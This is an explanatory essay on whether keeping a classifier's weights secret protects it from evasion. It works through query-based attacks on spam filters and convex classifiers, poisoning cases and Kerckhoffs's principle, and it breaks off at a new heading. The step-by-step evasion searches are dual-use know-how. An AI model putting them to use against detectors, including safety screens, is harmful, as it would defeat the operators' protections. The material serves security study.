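# Whether secret model parameters protect classifiers from evasion

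## Evasion, and what a defender can keep secret

A company that runs a spam filter usually keeps the filter's workings private, especially the numbers that set how strongly each word counts for or against a message. But a spammer can open an account with a public mail service, send messages to it and check which ones arrive. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) uses this spammer as its motivating example. The same situation arises wherever an operator hides a detector's workings but lets the public use it, as with malware scanners, fraud checks and the screens that AI companies put around language models. Does hiding the numbers stop such an attacker from evading the detector?

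### Evasion and its cost

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class. Detectors usually have two classes, malicious and harmless. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it classifies every input. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had almost 290,000 features (properties of a message, such as whether it contains a given word) and one weight per feature. A linear filter adds up the weights of the features present in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold.

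Suppose a small filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 5. It gives "pills" a weight of 4, "discount" 3, "order" 1, "meeting" −1, "attached" −2 and "thesis" −3. A message with "pills", "discount" and "order" scores 8, so the filter blocks it. Adding "thesis" lowers the score to 5, and the message goes through. Adding "meeting" and "attached" instead also works, but takes two words rather than one.

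This is evasion: changing an input so that a trained, fixed classifier gives the verdict the attacker wants. Evasion cost measures how far the evading input departs from the input the attacker wanted to use. Lowd and Meek write it as a weighted sum of changes,

$$A(x)=\sum_i c_i\,|x_i-x^A_i|$$

where $x^A$ is the message the spammer would ideally send and $c_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$. The prices need not be equal. In the toy filter, deleting "pills" also gets the message through with a single change, but someone who sells pills would hardly call that cheap.

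The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that evades a given classifier. If every change costs the same, this minimum is one word for the toy filter. An evading input is near-optimal if its cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, so the version with two extra words qualifies only if ε is at least 1.

Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples the classifier learns from. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call poisoning a causative attack and count evasion among exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. Poisoning can have the same aim as evasion, which is to get malicious input past the classifier. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that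 later malicious mail would pass. In an experiment that Huang and colleagues describe, an attacker added spurious traffic to a network while an anomaly detector was learning what normal traffic looked like. Raising average traffic by 10% increased the attacker's later success rate at evading the detector from 3.67% to 28%. Unlike evasion, which works even on a detector that never changes, poisoning requires a detector that learns from data the attacker can influence.

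### What a defender can hide

Parameters are only one of the things a mail provider could keep to itself. Working outwards from the inside of the system, it could hide:

- the parameters, without which a spammer cannot compute a message's score at home or read off which edits would lower it most;
- the architecture, meaning the form of the function (a weighted sum, say, or a neural network), so that the spammer does not know which method of attack fits;
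- the training data, which a spammer could otherwise use to train a similar filter and practise on it;
- the features, since a spammer who does not know what the filter counts cannot tell which edits will register at all;
- the numerical score, which leaves only a yes or a no, so that an edit which helps a little looks the same as one which does nothing;
- the verdict itself, in which case the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess.

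Some of these secrets can be derived from others. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* notes that anyone with the exact training data and configuration of a naive Bayes filter could work out its exact weights, because naive Bayes sets each weight by comparing how often a word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. An attacker without the training data can partly substitute public text. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often they occur in Reuters news articles than in a public archive of spam, and estimated that adding 112 words from the top of the list would get a typical blocked message past their naive Bayes filter. Getting past their maximum entropy filter, which also uses a weighted sum but is fitted differently, would take 735 words from the same list. With a list built from old USENET postings, the estimates were 257 words for naive Bayes and 149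 for maximum entropy. The better list depended on the filter, so hiding which kind was running gave some protection, at least against a spammer who could not test the lists.

Huang and colleagues nonetheless advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system must stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They allow more room for secrecy about training data, which operators often protect anyway, though spammers always know part of it because they wrote the spam. They are wary of relying on secret features because many detectors use the same obvious ones. The Hotmail trial supports this caution for spam. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a median of 23 word changes to get a message past the naive Bayes filter when it could experiment with 23,000 dictionary words, and 31 when it had a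 random 1,000. Not knowing most of the feature list therefore added about eight changes. Spam may be an easy case for attackers, since most of the features are visible in the message. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that features can be hard to reverse-engineer in malware detection.

The mail-security company Proofpoint exposed its spam scores by writing them into the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers collected the scores and built a copycat model from which an attacker could learn how to write emails that score well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the problem as low in severity. The company recommended a setting that stops mail to invalid addresses from bouncing back with the header attached, and gave customers the option to remove the header altogether. It also argued that the copied score was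 an interim one that did not itself decide what to block, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that a newer engine scored mail separately for each recipient. Proofpoint was defending its own product and gave no test results. Its response also mixes two kinds of protection, hiding the scores by removing the header and changing the rules so often that what an attacker has learned goes out of date, whether or not the scores are hidden.

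A filter's verdicts are harder to keep secret. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recommends denying spammers any feedback, including non-delivery reports and the error codes that mail servers return. That works against an outsider, but a spammer with an account on the service can check which test messages reach the inbox, and a provider cannot hide the inbox from its customers. Lowd and Meek found that a spammer who could get feedback by sending test messages needed 30 added words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter, while one who could not needed as many as 150. Even the figure of 150 assumes that the spammer without feedback picked the right source of words for the filter.

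White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Black-box access means the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the parameters. Most real attackers have something between full knowledge and access to labels alone. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who knows the features and has data like the training data. It reserves "white-box" for attackers who also have the training data, but this hardly matters for evasion because the data add nothing once the attacker has the trained classifier. Black-box access also varies. Some services return a score and others only a label, and many limit the number of inputs a user may submit. A decision query, which the theoretical papers call a membership query, is an input that an attacker submits to learn only its label. A spammer who cannot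 see even the label has less than black-box access.

### What the attacker is after

In arguments about secret models, people often confuse three different attacker goals: recovering the parameters, building a copy that behaves like the original, and finding one input that evades the classifier. The term "extraction" covers only the first two.

A copy can make all the same decisions as the original without having the same parameters. Doubling every weight and the threshold of a linear filter changes none of its decisions, so no number of decision queries could distinguish the doubled filter from the original. Lowd and Meek use this in one of their attacks, setting one weight to 1 or −1 and measuring the others relative to it. The resulting copy blocks and delivers almost exactly the same messages as the target, so it is as useful to an attacker as the real parameters. A spammer can then test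 edits on the copy without being observed or querying the target.

Yet a spammer can get a message delivered without having a copy of the filter. The toy filter blocks the spammer's original message but lets through the version with "meeting" and "attached" added. From those two verdicts the spammer can infer only that the two added weights sum to a negative number. The weights of "pills", "discount" and "thesis" remain unknown, as does the threshold. If the filter had 290,000 weights, two such messages would leave nearly all of them unknown. Lowd and Meek define the attacker's goal as "not to perfectly model the classifier" but to find good inputs that it fails to flag.

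The spammer in this example was lucky with the choice of words. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of classifiers, an attacker can find a way to evade the classifier by systematic search, without relying on luck, and still leave it "largely unspecified".

### When secrecy counts as protection

Suppose a fixed classifier has hidden parameters, and an attacker can submit inputs and see the verdicts. Secrecy protects the classifier if it raises the number of queries, the evasion cost or the risk of being caught above what the attacker will accept. The baseline is the same attacker and classifier with the parameters published.

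Secrecy has no effect on the minimal adversarial cost, which depends only on the classifier and the attacker's cost function. If one word is enough to get a message through, it is enough whether or not anyone knows the word. Secrecy can, however, make the attacker settle for a higher-cost input or use queries to find a low-cost one. In the Hotmail trial, the effect was mostly to require queries. Lowd and Meek ran their search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, simulating a spammer who sends mail to a test account. The median cost of a disguise was 10% to 17% above the minimum, depending on the combination, and no disguise exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000, for the maximum entropy filter and a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for naive Bayes and the full dictionary. The longest search took almost 6.5 million.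 These figures exclude the runs (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy) in which the search could not start because swapping words between a spam message and a legitimate one revealed no single word that changed the filter's verdict.

A quarter of a million test messages is probably more than a spammer will send if the provider watches for accounts that receive mail like this. If it does not, the spammer can automate the job and use the result on a very large mailing. The figure is also not a minimum, since Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of the domain would cut the number of queries considerably.

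Huang and colleagues argue that real attackers are more limited than the theory assumes but also have an easier goal. The theory lets an attacker query any combination of feature values, but a real attacker has to send actual emails, and some combinations correspond to no message that anyone could write. With hundreds of thousands of features, even a number of queries that counts as efficient in theory may be too many in practice. However, real attackers do not need a near-optimal input and can stop once they find one that is good enough for their purposes.

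Nobody in this early work measured the attacker's risk of being caught. Nelson and colleagues note that their searches start from the very message the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, but they don't pursue this because they are studying the best possible attack. Huang and colleagues list detecting suspicious queries and returning misleading answers among the promising defences, and say that no proven defence against evasion existed in 2011. For a mail provider, the risk of detection may matter most, because a spammer who doesn't know the weights has to send queries, and these expose the spammer. With published weights, the spammer could do all the work offline.

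Companies also keep models secret for reasons unrelated to evasion. NIST classifies the leak of a model's weights, architecture or training data as a privacy compromise, and evasion as an integrity violation. A competitor who copies a spam filter takes something its maker paid to build, even if the competitor never sends spam. A model trained on medical records may reveal facts about patients to someone with no interest in changing its outputs. Either risk can justify keeping a model's weights secret, even if a persistent attacker can still evade the model.

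## Finding one evading input takes less than learning the classifier

An attacker who can only submit inputs does not always need to learn the classifier before evading it. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear filters with numerical features first recovers the weights, then uses them to find the smallest change that evades the filter. Nelson and colleagues' attack, published in final form in 2012, skips the recovery step and still guarantees a near-optimal change for a much larger family of classifiers.

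### What the attacker has to find

For a classifier $f$, write $\mathcal{X}_f^-$ for the set of inputs that $f$ lets through, and $A(x)$ for the evasion cost of an input $x$. The minimal adversarial cost is

$$\mathrm{MAC}(f)=\inf_{x\in\mathcal{X}_f^-}A(x)$$

where "inf" (infimum) means the largest number that no passing input undercuts. A plain minimum may not exist, because passing inputs can come ever closer to a cost without reaching it. The near-optimal evading inputs form the set

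$$\epsilon\text{-IMAC}(f)=\{x\in\mathcal{X}_f^- : A(x)\le(1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{MAC}(f)\}$$

The attacker starts with an input $x^A$ that $f$ flags and an input $x^-$ that $f$ lets through. For a spammer, $x^-$ can be any ordinary email. The attacker knows which family of classifiers $f$ belongs to, such as linear classifiers, but not which member it is. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the features.

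### Learning the weights first

Suppose filter A scores inputs on three numerical features with weights (4, 2, 1) and flags any score above 10. The attacker wants to submit (3, 2, 1), which scores 17, and knows that (0, 0, 0) passes. The attacker considers a one-unit change equally undesirable in every feature.

Lowd and Meek's attacker changes the flagged input to match the passing one, one feature at a time, until the classifier passes it. Here, changing feature 1 is enough, since (0, 2, 1) scores only 5. The attacker then bisects on feature 1 and finds the boundary at 1.25. Next, the attacker lowers feature 1 by one more unit, to 0.25, and finds how far each other feature must rise, on its own, to bring the input back to the boundary. Feature 2 must rise by 2 and feature 3 by 4, so their weights are a half and a quarter of feature 1's.

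Once the attacker knows the weights up to scale, they change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit of change. Spreading the change over several features never reduces the total cost, because the other features lower the score less per unit of cost. The attacker therefore lowers feature 1 from 3 to 1.25, at the minimum cost of 1.75.

The attacker measured more than necessary, working out two ratios but using only the fact that both are below 1. With a thousand features, there would be 999 ratios to measure, but the attacker only needs to know which feature ranks highest.

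### Why the rest can stay unknown

Every verdict rules out some members of the family. The members that fit all the verdicts so far make up what learning theorists call the version space, written $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$. Someone who wants a copy of the classifier has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree on nearly every input, since any of them could be the real one. Someone who wants to evade it can stop as soon as one input is a near-optimal evasion of every remaining candidate. Nelson and colleagues write this condition as

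$$\bigcap_{f\in\hat{\mathcal{F}}}\epsilon\text{-IMAC}(f)\neq\emptyset$$

The candidates can disagree about everything else.

Whether an attacker can easily reach that point depends on the family of classifiers. Nelson and colleagues study convex-inducing classifiers, in which at least one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a linear filter, both classes are convex. A filter that flags an input only when several linear scores all exceed their thresholds has a convex flagged class. An anomaly detector that accepts only inputs inside a sphere has a convex passing class.

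If the flagged class is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of changes (an ℓ1 cost), the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around $x^A$ (an octahedron in three dimensions). With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners, and the attacker reaches each one by raising or lowering a single feature until the cost is $C$. Every other point in the diamond is a weighted average of corners, so if the classifier flags all the corners, it must flag the whole diamond. In that case, $2D$ queries prove that no evading input costs $C$ or less. If a corner passes, the attacker has an evading input that costs $C$. Either result narrows the range in which the minimal cost can lie, and the attacker can repeat the test with a new $C$ inside that range.

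### Twenty-six queries against two filters

Filter B has weights (4, 0.5, 3) and flags inputs that score above 9. It gives the attacker's preferred input, (3, 2, 1), a score of 16. The attacker faces either filter A or filter B and knows neither set of weights.

The passing input (0, 0, 0) costs 6, so the minimal cost is at most 6. Suppose the attacker also knows that no input with a cost below 0.06 passes. Nelson and colleagues give a short preliminary search that finds such a lower bound if one exists. With ε = 0.1, the attacker has to bring the upper bound to within a factor of 1.1 of the lower bound. Because the target is a ratio, each trial cost is the geometric mean of the two bounds, and the first is √(0.06 × 6) = 0.6. At each cost the attacker tries the six corners, starting with "feature 1 down", and stops at the first one that passes.

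| Cost tried | Queries | Verdicts | Minimal cost now between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | all flagged | 0.6 and 6 |
| 1.897 | 1 | "feature 1 down" passes | 0.6 and 1.897 |
| 1.067 | 6 | all flagged | 1.067 and 1.897 |
| 1.423 | 6 | all flagged | 1.423 and 1.897 |
| 1.643 | 6 | all flagged | 1.643 and 1.897 |
| 1.766 | 1 | "feature 1 down" passes | 1.643 and 1.766 |

The last two bounds differ by a factor of 1.07, so the search ends after 26 queries with the input (1.234, 2, 1). Filter A scores it at 9.94 and filter B at 8.94, each just under its threshold. The minimum is 1.75 for both filters, and the attacker's result is less than 1% above it.

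The two filters return the same verdict on all 26 queries, so the attacker cannot tell which one let the input through. They would differ on (0, 6, 0), which A would flag with a score of 12 and B would pass with a score of 3, but the attacker has no reason to send that query. A third filter, with weights (4, −1, −1) and a threshold of 2, would also return the same 26 verdicts, so the attacker does not know whether features 2 and 3 raise or lower an input's score.

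The attacker can evade the classifier without knowing any of this. Any classifier that has a convex flagged class and gives these results flags everything up to a cost of 1.643 and passes (1.234, 2, 1). So the cost of the attacker's input is within 1.1 times the minimum for every such classifier, and the intersection condition holds.

Trying the right corner first increased the number of queries. If the attacker had left "feature 1 down" until last, the other five corners would have been flagged at a cost of 1.897. By convexity, no lower-cost input in those five directions can pass, so the attacker could have dropped them. Testing the remaining four costs would then have taken one query each, for a total of 16 queries.

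### How the number of queries grows

The number of bisection steps is

$$L=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log(C_0^-/C_0^+)}{\log(1+\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

where $C_0^-$ and $C_0^+$ are the upper and lower bounds on the minimal cost at the start. In the example their ratio is 100 and $L$ is 6. Each step takes at most $2D$ queries, so the plain search needs at most $2DL$. That would be 36 for three features.

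For 1,000 features, an initial cost ratio of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, $L$ is 7 and the bound is 14,000 queries. Most of that total comes from the number of features. $L$ grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the initial ratio, so raising the ratio from a thousand to a million adds one step, or at most 2,000 queries. The bound is similar in scale to the medians of 9,000 to 25,000 queries in the Hotmail trial for a spammer limited to 1,000 words, although Lowd and Meek used a different search there, suited to words that are either present or absent.

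Nelson and colleagues also give an improved search, which bisects for about √L steps along one direction before it checks the others. It needs on the order of $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$ queries. For 1,000 features and $L$ = 7, its explicit bound is 14,007 queries, slightly worse than the plain search's. Its bound becomes the lower of the two when the attacker wants more precision. At ε = 0.001, $L$ rises to 13, and the bounds are 26,000 queries for the plain search and 18,013 for the improved one.

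No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) proves that any method needs at least $\max(D, L)$ queries when the flagged class is convex. The proof constructs two classifiers that return the same verdicts on every query but share no near-optimal evading input. Filters A and B also return the same verdicts, but they do share a near-optimal evading input.

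Three features are enough to illustrate the part of the bound that depends on $D$. Suppose the attacker stops after two queries, both flagged. The two inputs and $x^A$ lie in a single plane. The flagged class could be a thick body that extends far from $x^A in every direction, or a thin plate that extends far within the plane but ends just outside it, so that a tiny step off the plane would evade the classifier. Both shapes fit the verdicts, and an input close enough to $x^A$ to be near-optimal for the plate is still inside the thick body. The attacker needs at least a third query, off the plane, to tell them apart. The part that depends on $L$ comes from a classifier that always returns whichever verdict leaves the attacker the wider range to search.

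With 1,000 features, an attacker needs between 1,000 and 14,000 queries in the worst case. Hiding the parameters of such a classifier can therefore force the attacker to make thousands of queries, but the number grows only in proportion to the number of features.

### What learning the whole class would cost

A general convex class can have far more detail than any such number of queries could reveal. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, consider a learner who wants to reconstruct an unknown convex body up to a small error δ, measured as a share of its volume. The learner can submit membership queries and can also draw random points from inside the body, a help that an attacker on a classifier may not have. For values of δ between $8/D$ and 1/8, they show that succeeding more than half the time takes at least

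$$2^{\Omega(\sqrt{D/\delta})}$$

queries and samples, where Ω stands for "at least some constant times".

The proof uses the high-dimensional counterpart of an octahedron. Each face either has a low pyramid on it or is flat, and the pyramids are low enough that the body is convex whichever faces have one. In three dimensions there are eight faces, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible bodies. In $D$ dimensions there are $2^D$ faces. A query at a point where a pyramid might be reveals only whether that pyramid exists, so a learner that makes a modest number of queries learns nothing about almost all of the faces.

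All the pyramids together add only a fraction $1/(D-1)$ to the volume, so a learner could ignore them and still be nearly right. To rule this out, Goyal and Rademacher take the product of several such bodies, which has a higher dimension and compounds the small differences. This step puts the square root of the dimension in the exponent. Nelson and colleagues cite the result as showing complexity exponential in the dimension itself, which is a little stronger than the theorem. Goyal and Rademacher do note that learners that make no random choices need exponentially many membership queries, which follows from earlier work on estimating volume.

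The octahedron is also the diamond that the evading attacker probes. It has $2D$ corners and $2^D$ faces, so with 20 features it has 40 corners and more than a million faces. A learner has to find out which faces have pyramids, while an attacker who wants to minimize ℓ1 distance needs only the corners. Suppose a detector flags exactly the inputs inside one of the bodies that Goyal and Rademacher built to defeat learners, with the attacker's preferred input at the centre and all features weighted equally. Every body in the family contains the whole octahedron, and a pyramid on a face never extends past a corner. An input just beyond one corner therefore evades every detector in the family at close to the smallest possible ℓ1 distance, and the same is true of the products.

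Both results are about worst cases. Some convex classes are easy to learn, and an attacker facing one could both copy the classifier and evade it.

### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Linear filters with numerical features are one such easy case. Lowd and Meek's method recovers all the weights with on the order of $L \cdot D$ queries, so skipping the recovery reduces the number of queries by a factor of about $\sqrt{L}$ at best. The example of filters A and B shows that evasion does not require the weights, but the attacker could have learned them with a modest number of further queries.

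With features that are simply present or absent, as words are in a spam filter, a gap opens up even for linear filters. Lowd and Meek prove that determining the sign of every weight is NP-hard, which means that no efficient procedure for it exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Imagine a filter whose weights are whole numbers, apart from one word with a tiny weight. That word can change a verdict only if some combination of the other words adds up exactly to the threshold, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a classic hard problem. (The hardness here is in the computation, whereas the other bounds count queries.)

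If every change counts equally, a spammer can use a polynomial number of queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts from a disguised message that passes and repeatedly tries to undo one change, or to replace two changes with a single new one, keeping each version that still passes. In the toy spam filter, adding "meeting" (−1) and "attached" (−2) got the message through, and undoing either addition gets it blocked again. Replacing both with "thesis" (−3) works, which leaves one change, and the spammer hasn't learned any weight exactly. The procedure cannot stop at more than twice the minimum. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the spam score more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the spammer would find that swap.

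Evasion takes more queries when the passing class is the convex one, as with many anomaly detectors. Checking corners no longer suffices, because a rounded passing region can touch the middle of one of the diamond's faces while every corner is flagged. Nelson and colleagues adapt a method by Bertsimas and Vempala for this case. The attacker takes a random walk inside the passing region to collect sample points, averages them to estimate its centre, and cuts away the side of the region that is too far from the input the attacker wants to use. With high probability, each cut removes about a third of the volume or more. Repeating this either finds a close enough input or makes it very unlikely that one exists. The query count is polynomial, on the order of $D^5$ if one ignores logarithmic factors, but for 1,000 features $D^5$ is $10^{15}$, so this search hardly endangers a hidden detector. Other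 methods need far fewer queries against simple detectors. A spherical boundary is fixed by its centre and radius, so an attacker who knew the shape could locate $D+1$ suitable points on the boundary and solve for both.

The choice of cost matters even more. Under an ℓ2 cost, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the inputs that cost at most $C$ form a round ball, and a ball has no corners to check. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the flagged class is convex, any algorithm can need at least

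$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For ε = 0.1 this is about 1,100 with 10 features and $10^{379}$ with 1,000.

The difficulty arises, for example, when the flagged class is a ball around $x^A$ with one slice cut off. The shortest way out of the class is through the slice. Anyone with the parameters can see where the slice is, but an attacker who can only query the classifier has to search for it, and in high dimensions even a fairly deep slice takes up a vanishing share of the ball's surface. Secrecy therefore protects this classifier against the optimal attack, which would be trivial if the parameters were published.

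An attacker who misses the slice can still evade with any point just outside the ball. If the slice is only deep enough to cut the cost by a tenth, the cost of that point is only about a tenth above the minimum. Deeper slices are easier to find, but finding one that halves the cost can still take some $10^{62}$ queries with 1,000 features. If all features are weighted equally, the $2D$ corners from the ℓ1 search always get an attacker to within a factor of about √D of the minimum, which is about 32 for 1,000 features. Hiding the parameters can therefore force an attacker with an ℓ2 cost to accept several times the minimum. Similar exponential bounds hold for an ℓ∞ cost, which counts only the largest change to any feature, as long as the attacker insists on less than twice the minimum.

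Without convexity, a search may have no structure to exploit. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that lets through exactly two inputs and flags everything else. An attacker who knows one of them, and would much prefer the other, can find it only by luck or by trying every combination of features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations, whereas someone with the parameters could identify the other input directly. Neural networks' classes are also not convex in general, so neither the guarantees for the attacker nor the bounds that favour the defender apply to them directly.

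## Kerckhoffs's principle and whether parameters can serve as a key

Every secure system depends on some secret. A bank relies on its customers' passwords and an encrypted messaging service on its users' keys, but nobody calls this security through obscurity, which means relying mainly on the secrecy of a system's design or workings. An operator who hides a classifier's weights could likewise argue that the training method is in every textbook and the weights are the key. Whether this argument holds depends on what makes something a key, a question that dates back to the telegraph era.

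### The rule and its restatements

The rule dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. Three concern convenience. The cipher must suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The other three concern security. The enemy must be unable to break the cipher in practice, even if it is breakable in theory. The system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

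Kerckhoffs used "a system that needs secrecy" to mean one whose tables, codebooks or machines, as distinct from its key, have to stay hidden. He objected to such systems because too many people would hold these things, and any battle might put a set in enemy hands. He recalled a Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher during the Peninsular War and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. He thought the same risk was reason enough to condemn the codebook that the French army was using in his day.

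Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the rule into a mathematical assumption. He defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key:

$$E=T_i M$$

Here $M$ is the message, $E$ is the encrypted text and $i$ is the key. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He calls this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Under Shannon's definition, a codebreaker who doesn't know what type of cipher the sender used can treat the type as part of the key.

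Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design states that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. They also considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

### Three claims under one name

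People cite Kerckhoffs for three different pieces of advice: do not rely on keeping the design secret, assume the enemy knows it, and publish it. An operator can follow some of this advice and not the rest.

An operator can keep a system's details secret without relying on secrecy to protect it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a system can help to protect it. If an operator builds in the best protections available and also conceals how they work, attackers may have a harder time because they first have to figure the system out. Hall and colleagues object to concealment as the main protection, which they call risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

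*Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is more favourable to secrecy, although its author had helped to popularize the slogan against it. The author argues that secrecy makes attackers work harder and may expose them, since they have to probe the system to get past it. But the author calls such protection brittle, because little of it remains once attackers learn the secret, and those who keep quiet about their discovery can exploit it for a long time. The author therefore advises operators not to make secrecy their primary protection.

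Assuming that the enemy knows the design is a way to evaluate a system, and an operator can do this without publishing anything. Shannon's own paper grew out of a confidential 1946 report, later declassified. For defences against evasion, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker with complete knowledge, because a defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who knows less. The reverse does not hold. A mail provider can therefore give its own testers the weights, see how easily they get spam through, and still keep the weights private.

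Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue for publishing flaws on different grounds in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They argue that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers missed, and users who know about a flaw can protect themselves. Some hackers gain status by passing flaws around, so silence among professionals mostly keeps the information from defenders. One example is a weakness in the internet's domain name system. Attackers may know of such a problem long before most defenders do, and Bellovin and Bush think this lag probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system. They would still give a manufacturer a short warning before making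 a flaw public.

This argument applies only partly to a classifier's weights. Bellovin and Bush write about flaws that someone can repair once they are known. If adding one word gets a message past a spam filter, the provider can block that message, but the next spammer may find another word. A real repair may require a better classifier. Their point about sharing applies more directly, because spammers can share a disguise that works even if none of them has seen the weights.

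Publication also has a drawback and does not guarantee any benefit. The full version of Hall, Mundahl and Park's paper cites a warning from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. The paper also describes how NIST selects cryptographic standards. Every candidate must have a fully public description, and the security community then tries to find weaknesses in it. Companies use the resulting tools even in products whose wider design they keep secret.

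A classifier's developer could try to copy this arrangement by publishing the architecture and training method, inviting attacks on them, and keeping the deployed model's weights secret. But this follows Kerckhoffs's principle only if the weights can serve as a key.

### Part of the design or part of the key

Weights closely resemble a key in form. In a classifier written as $f_\theta(x)$, where θ stands for the weights, θ has the same role as $i$ in Shannon's definition because it picks one function out of a known family. Like Shannon's enemy, the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' analysis knows the family but not which function was picked.

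Unlike a cipher key, however, a spam filter's weights can't be picked at random. A good cipher works equally well with almost any key, but the weights have to separate spam from legitimate mail, so an attacker can partly guess them from knowing what spam looks like. The spammer who ranked words by how much more often they appear in Reuters articles than in spam was guessing weights this way.

In a comment on the CERIAS post, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that one can calculate exactly the odds of guessing a random key, but has no hope of calculating the odds that an enemy will guess an algorithm. Weights resemble the algorithm in this respect. A filter with 290,000 weights has an enormous number of possible settings, but the provider cannot tell how many remain plausible to someone with a similar collection of mail.

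Keeping only the weights secret also leaves outside reviewers with little to examine. Hall and colleagues note that in computer security, a system's design is usually clearly separate from the private data inside it. The separation is less clear for a trained model, because its properties depend on its training data and can't be learned from the untrained model alone. While a review of a cipher covers it under every key, a review of naive Bayes as a method does not establish whether a particular mail provider's filter lets messages through when someone adds "thesis" to them.

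A classifier's parameters are more like a codebook than a key. A linear spam filter pairs each word with a number, much as a codebook pairs each word with a code group. Either could be called a very long key, but Kerckhoffs held that an army should not need to keep its codebook secret, for the practical reason that too many people had copies.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, provided it has at least two properties. The secret must be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can generate a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that someone who queries the system cannot learn anything about it. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input are an acceptable secret. If a defence instead adds the same random vector to every output, that vector is not acceptable, because an attacker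 can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

### Can an operator replace the weights?

Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to a reprint of Kerckhoffs's article, that people often forget the part of his third requirement about changing keys. Changing a cipher's key takes moments and makes the old key useless for new messages. It is doubtful whether a classifier's parameters can be changed as quickly, or whether changing them would make the old parameters useless for evading the new classifier.

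Retraining a naive Bayes filter takes only a fresh word count, whereas retraining a large neural network may be expensive. But retraining naive Bayes on the same mail with the same settings produces exactly the same weights, so the secret stays the same. To change the weights, the provider has to change the data, the features or the method, and any of these changes may make the filter worse at catching spam.

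Changing a stolen password locks the thief out, but replacing a filter's weights may not stop an old attack, even if the new weights really are different. Replacing filter A with filter B changes all the relevant ratios between weights, yet both filters let through the input that the attacker found after 26 queries. If the operator suspects a leak and makes this change, the attacker can still use that input.

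An operator who has seen an evading input can choose weights that block it. This is ordinary maintenance, and it works just as well if the weights are public. But the operator cannot generate new weights blindly, as one generates a new password, and rely on them to block whatever evading inputs the attacker has found.

A replacement can also differ from the original on only a limited share of ordinary inputs. If two filters each misjudge 1% of a provider's mail, they can disagree on at most 2% of it. But evading messages are not typical mail, so the filters may well disagree on them. How often old evading inputs still work after retraining therefore has to be measured for each system. Transfer, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another, is a reason to expect that some will.

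Kerckhoffs had a similar dispute with officers who thought a weak cipher was good enough. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, and that an army could always change its keys. Kerckhoffs agreed that keys must be changeable but called this a deceptive advantage that nobody could count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. Until the army changed its key, the enemy could instantly read every new message sent with the broken one.

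Spammers benefit from the same delay. A disguise that gets one message through will keep getting copies through until the provider notices, and the spammer needs it to last only as long as the mailing. Frequent updates like Proofpoint's shorten this period, but only if they stop the old disguises from working.

### Can an attacker extract them?

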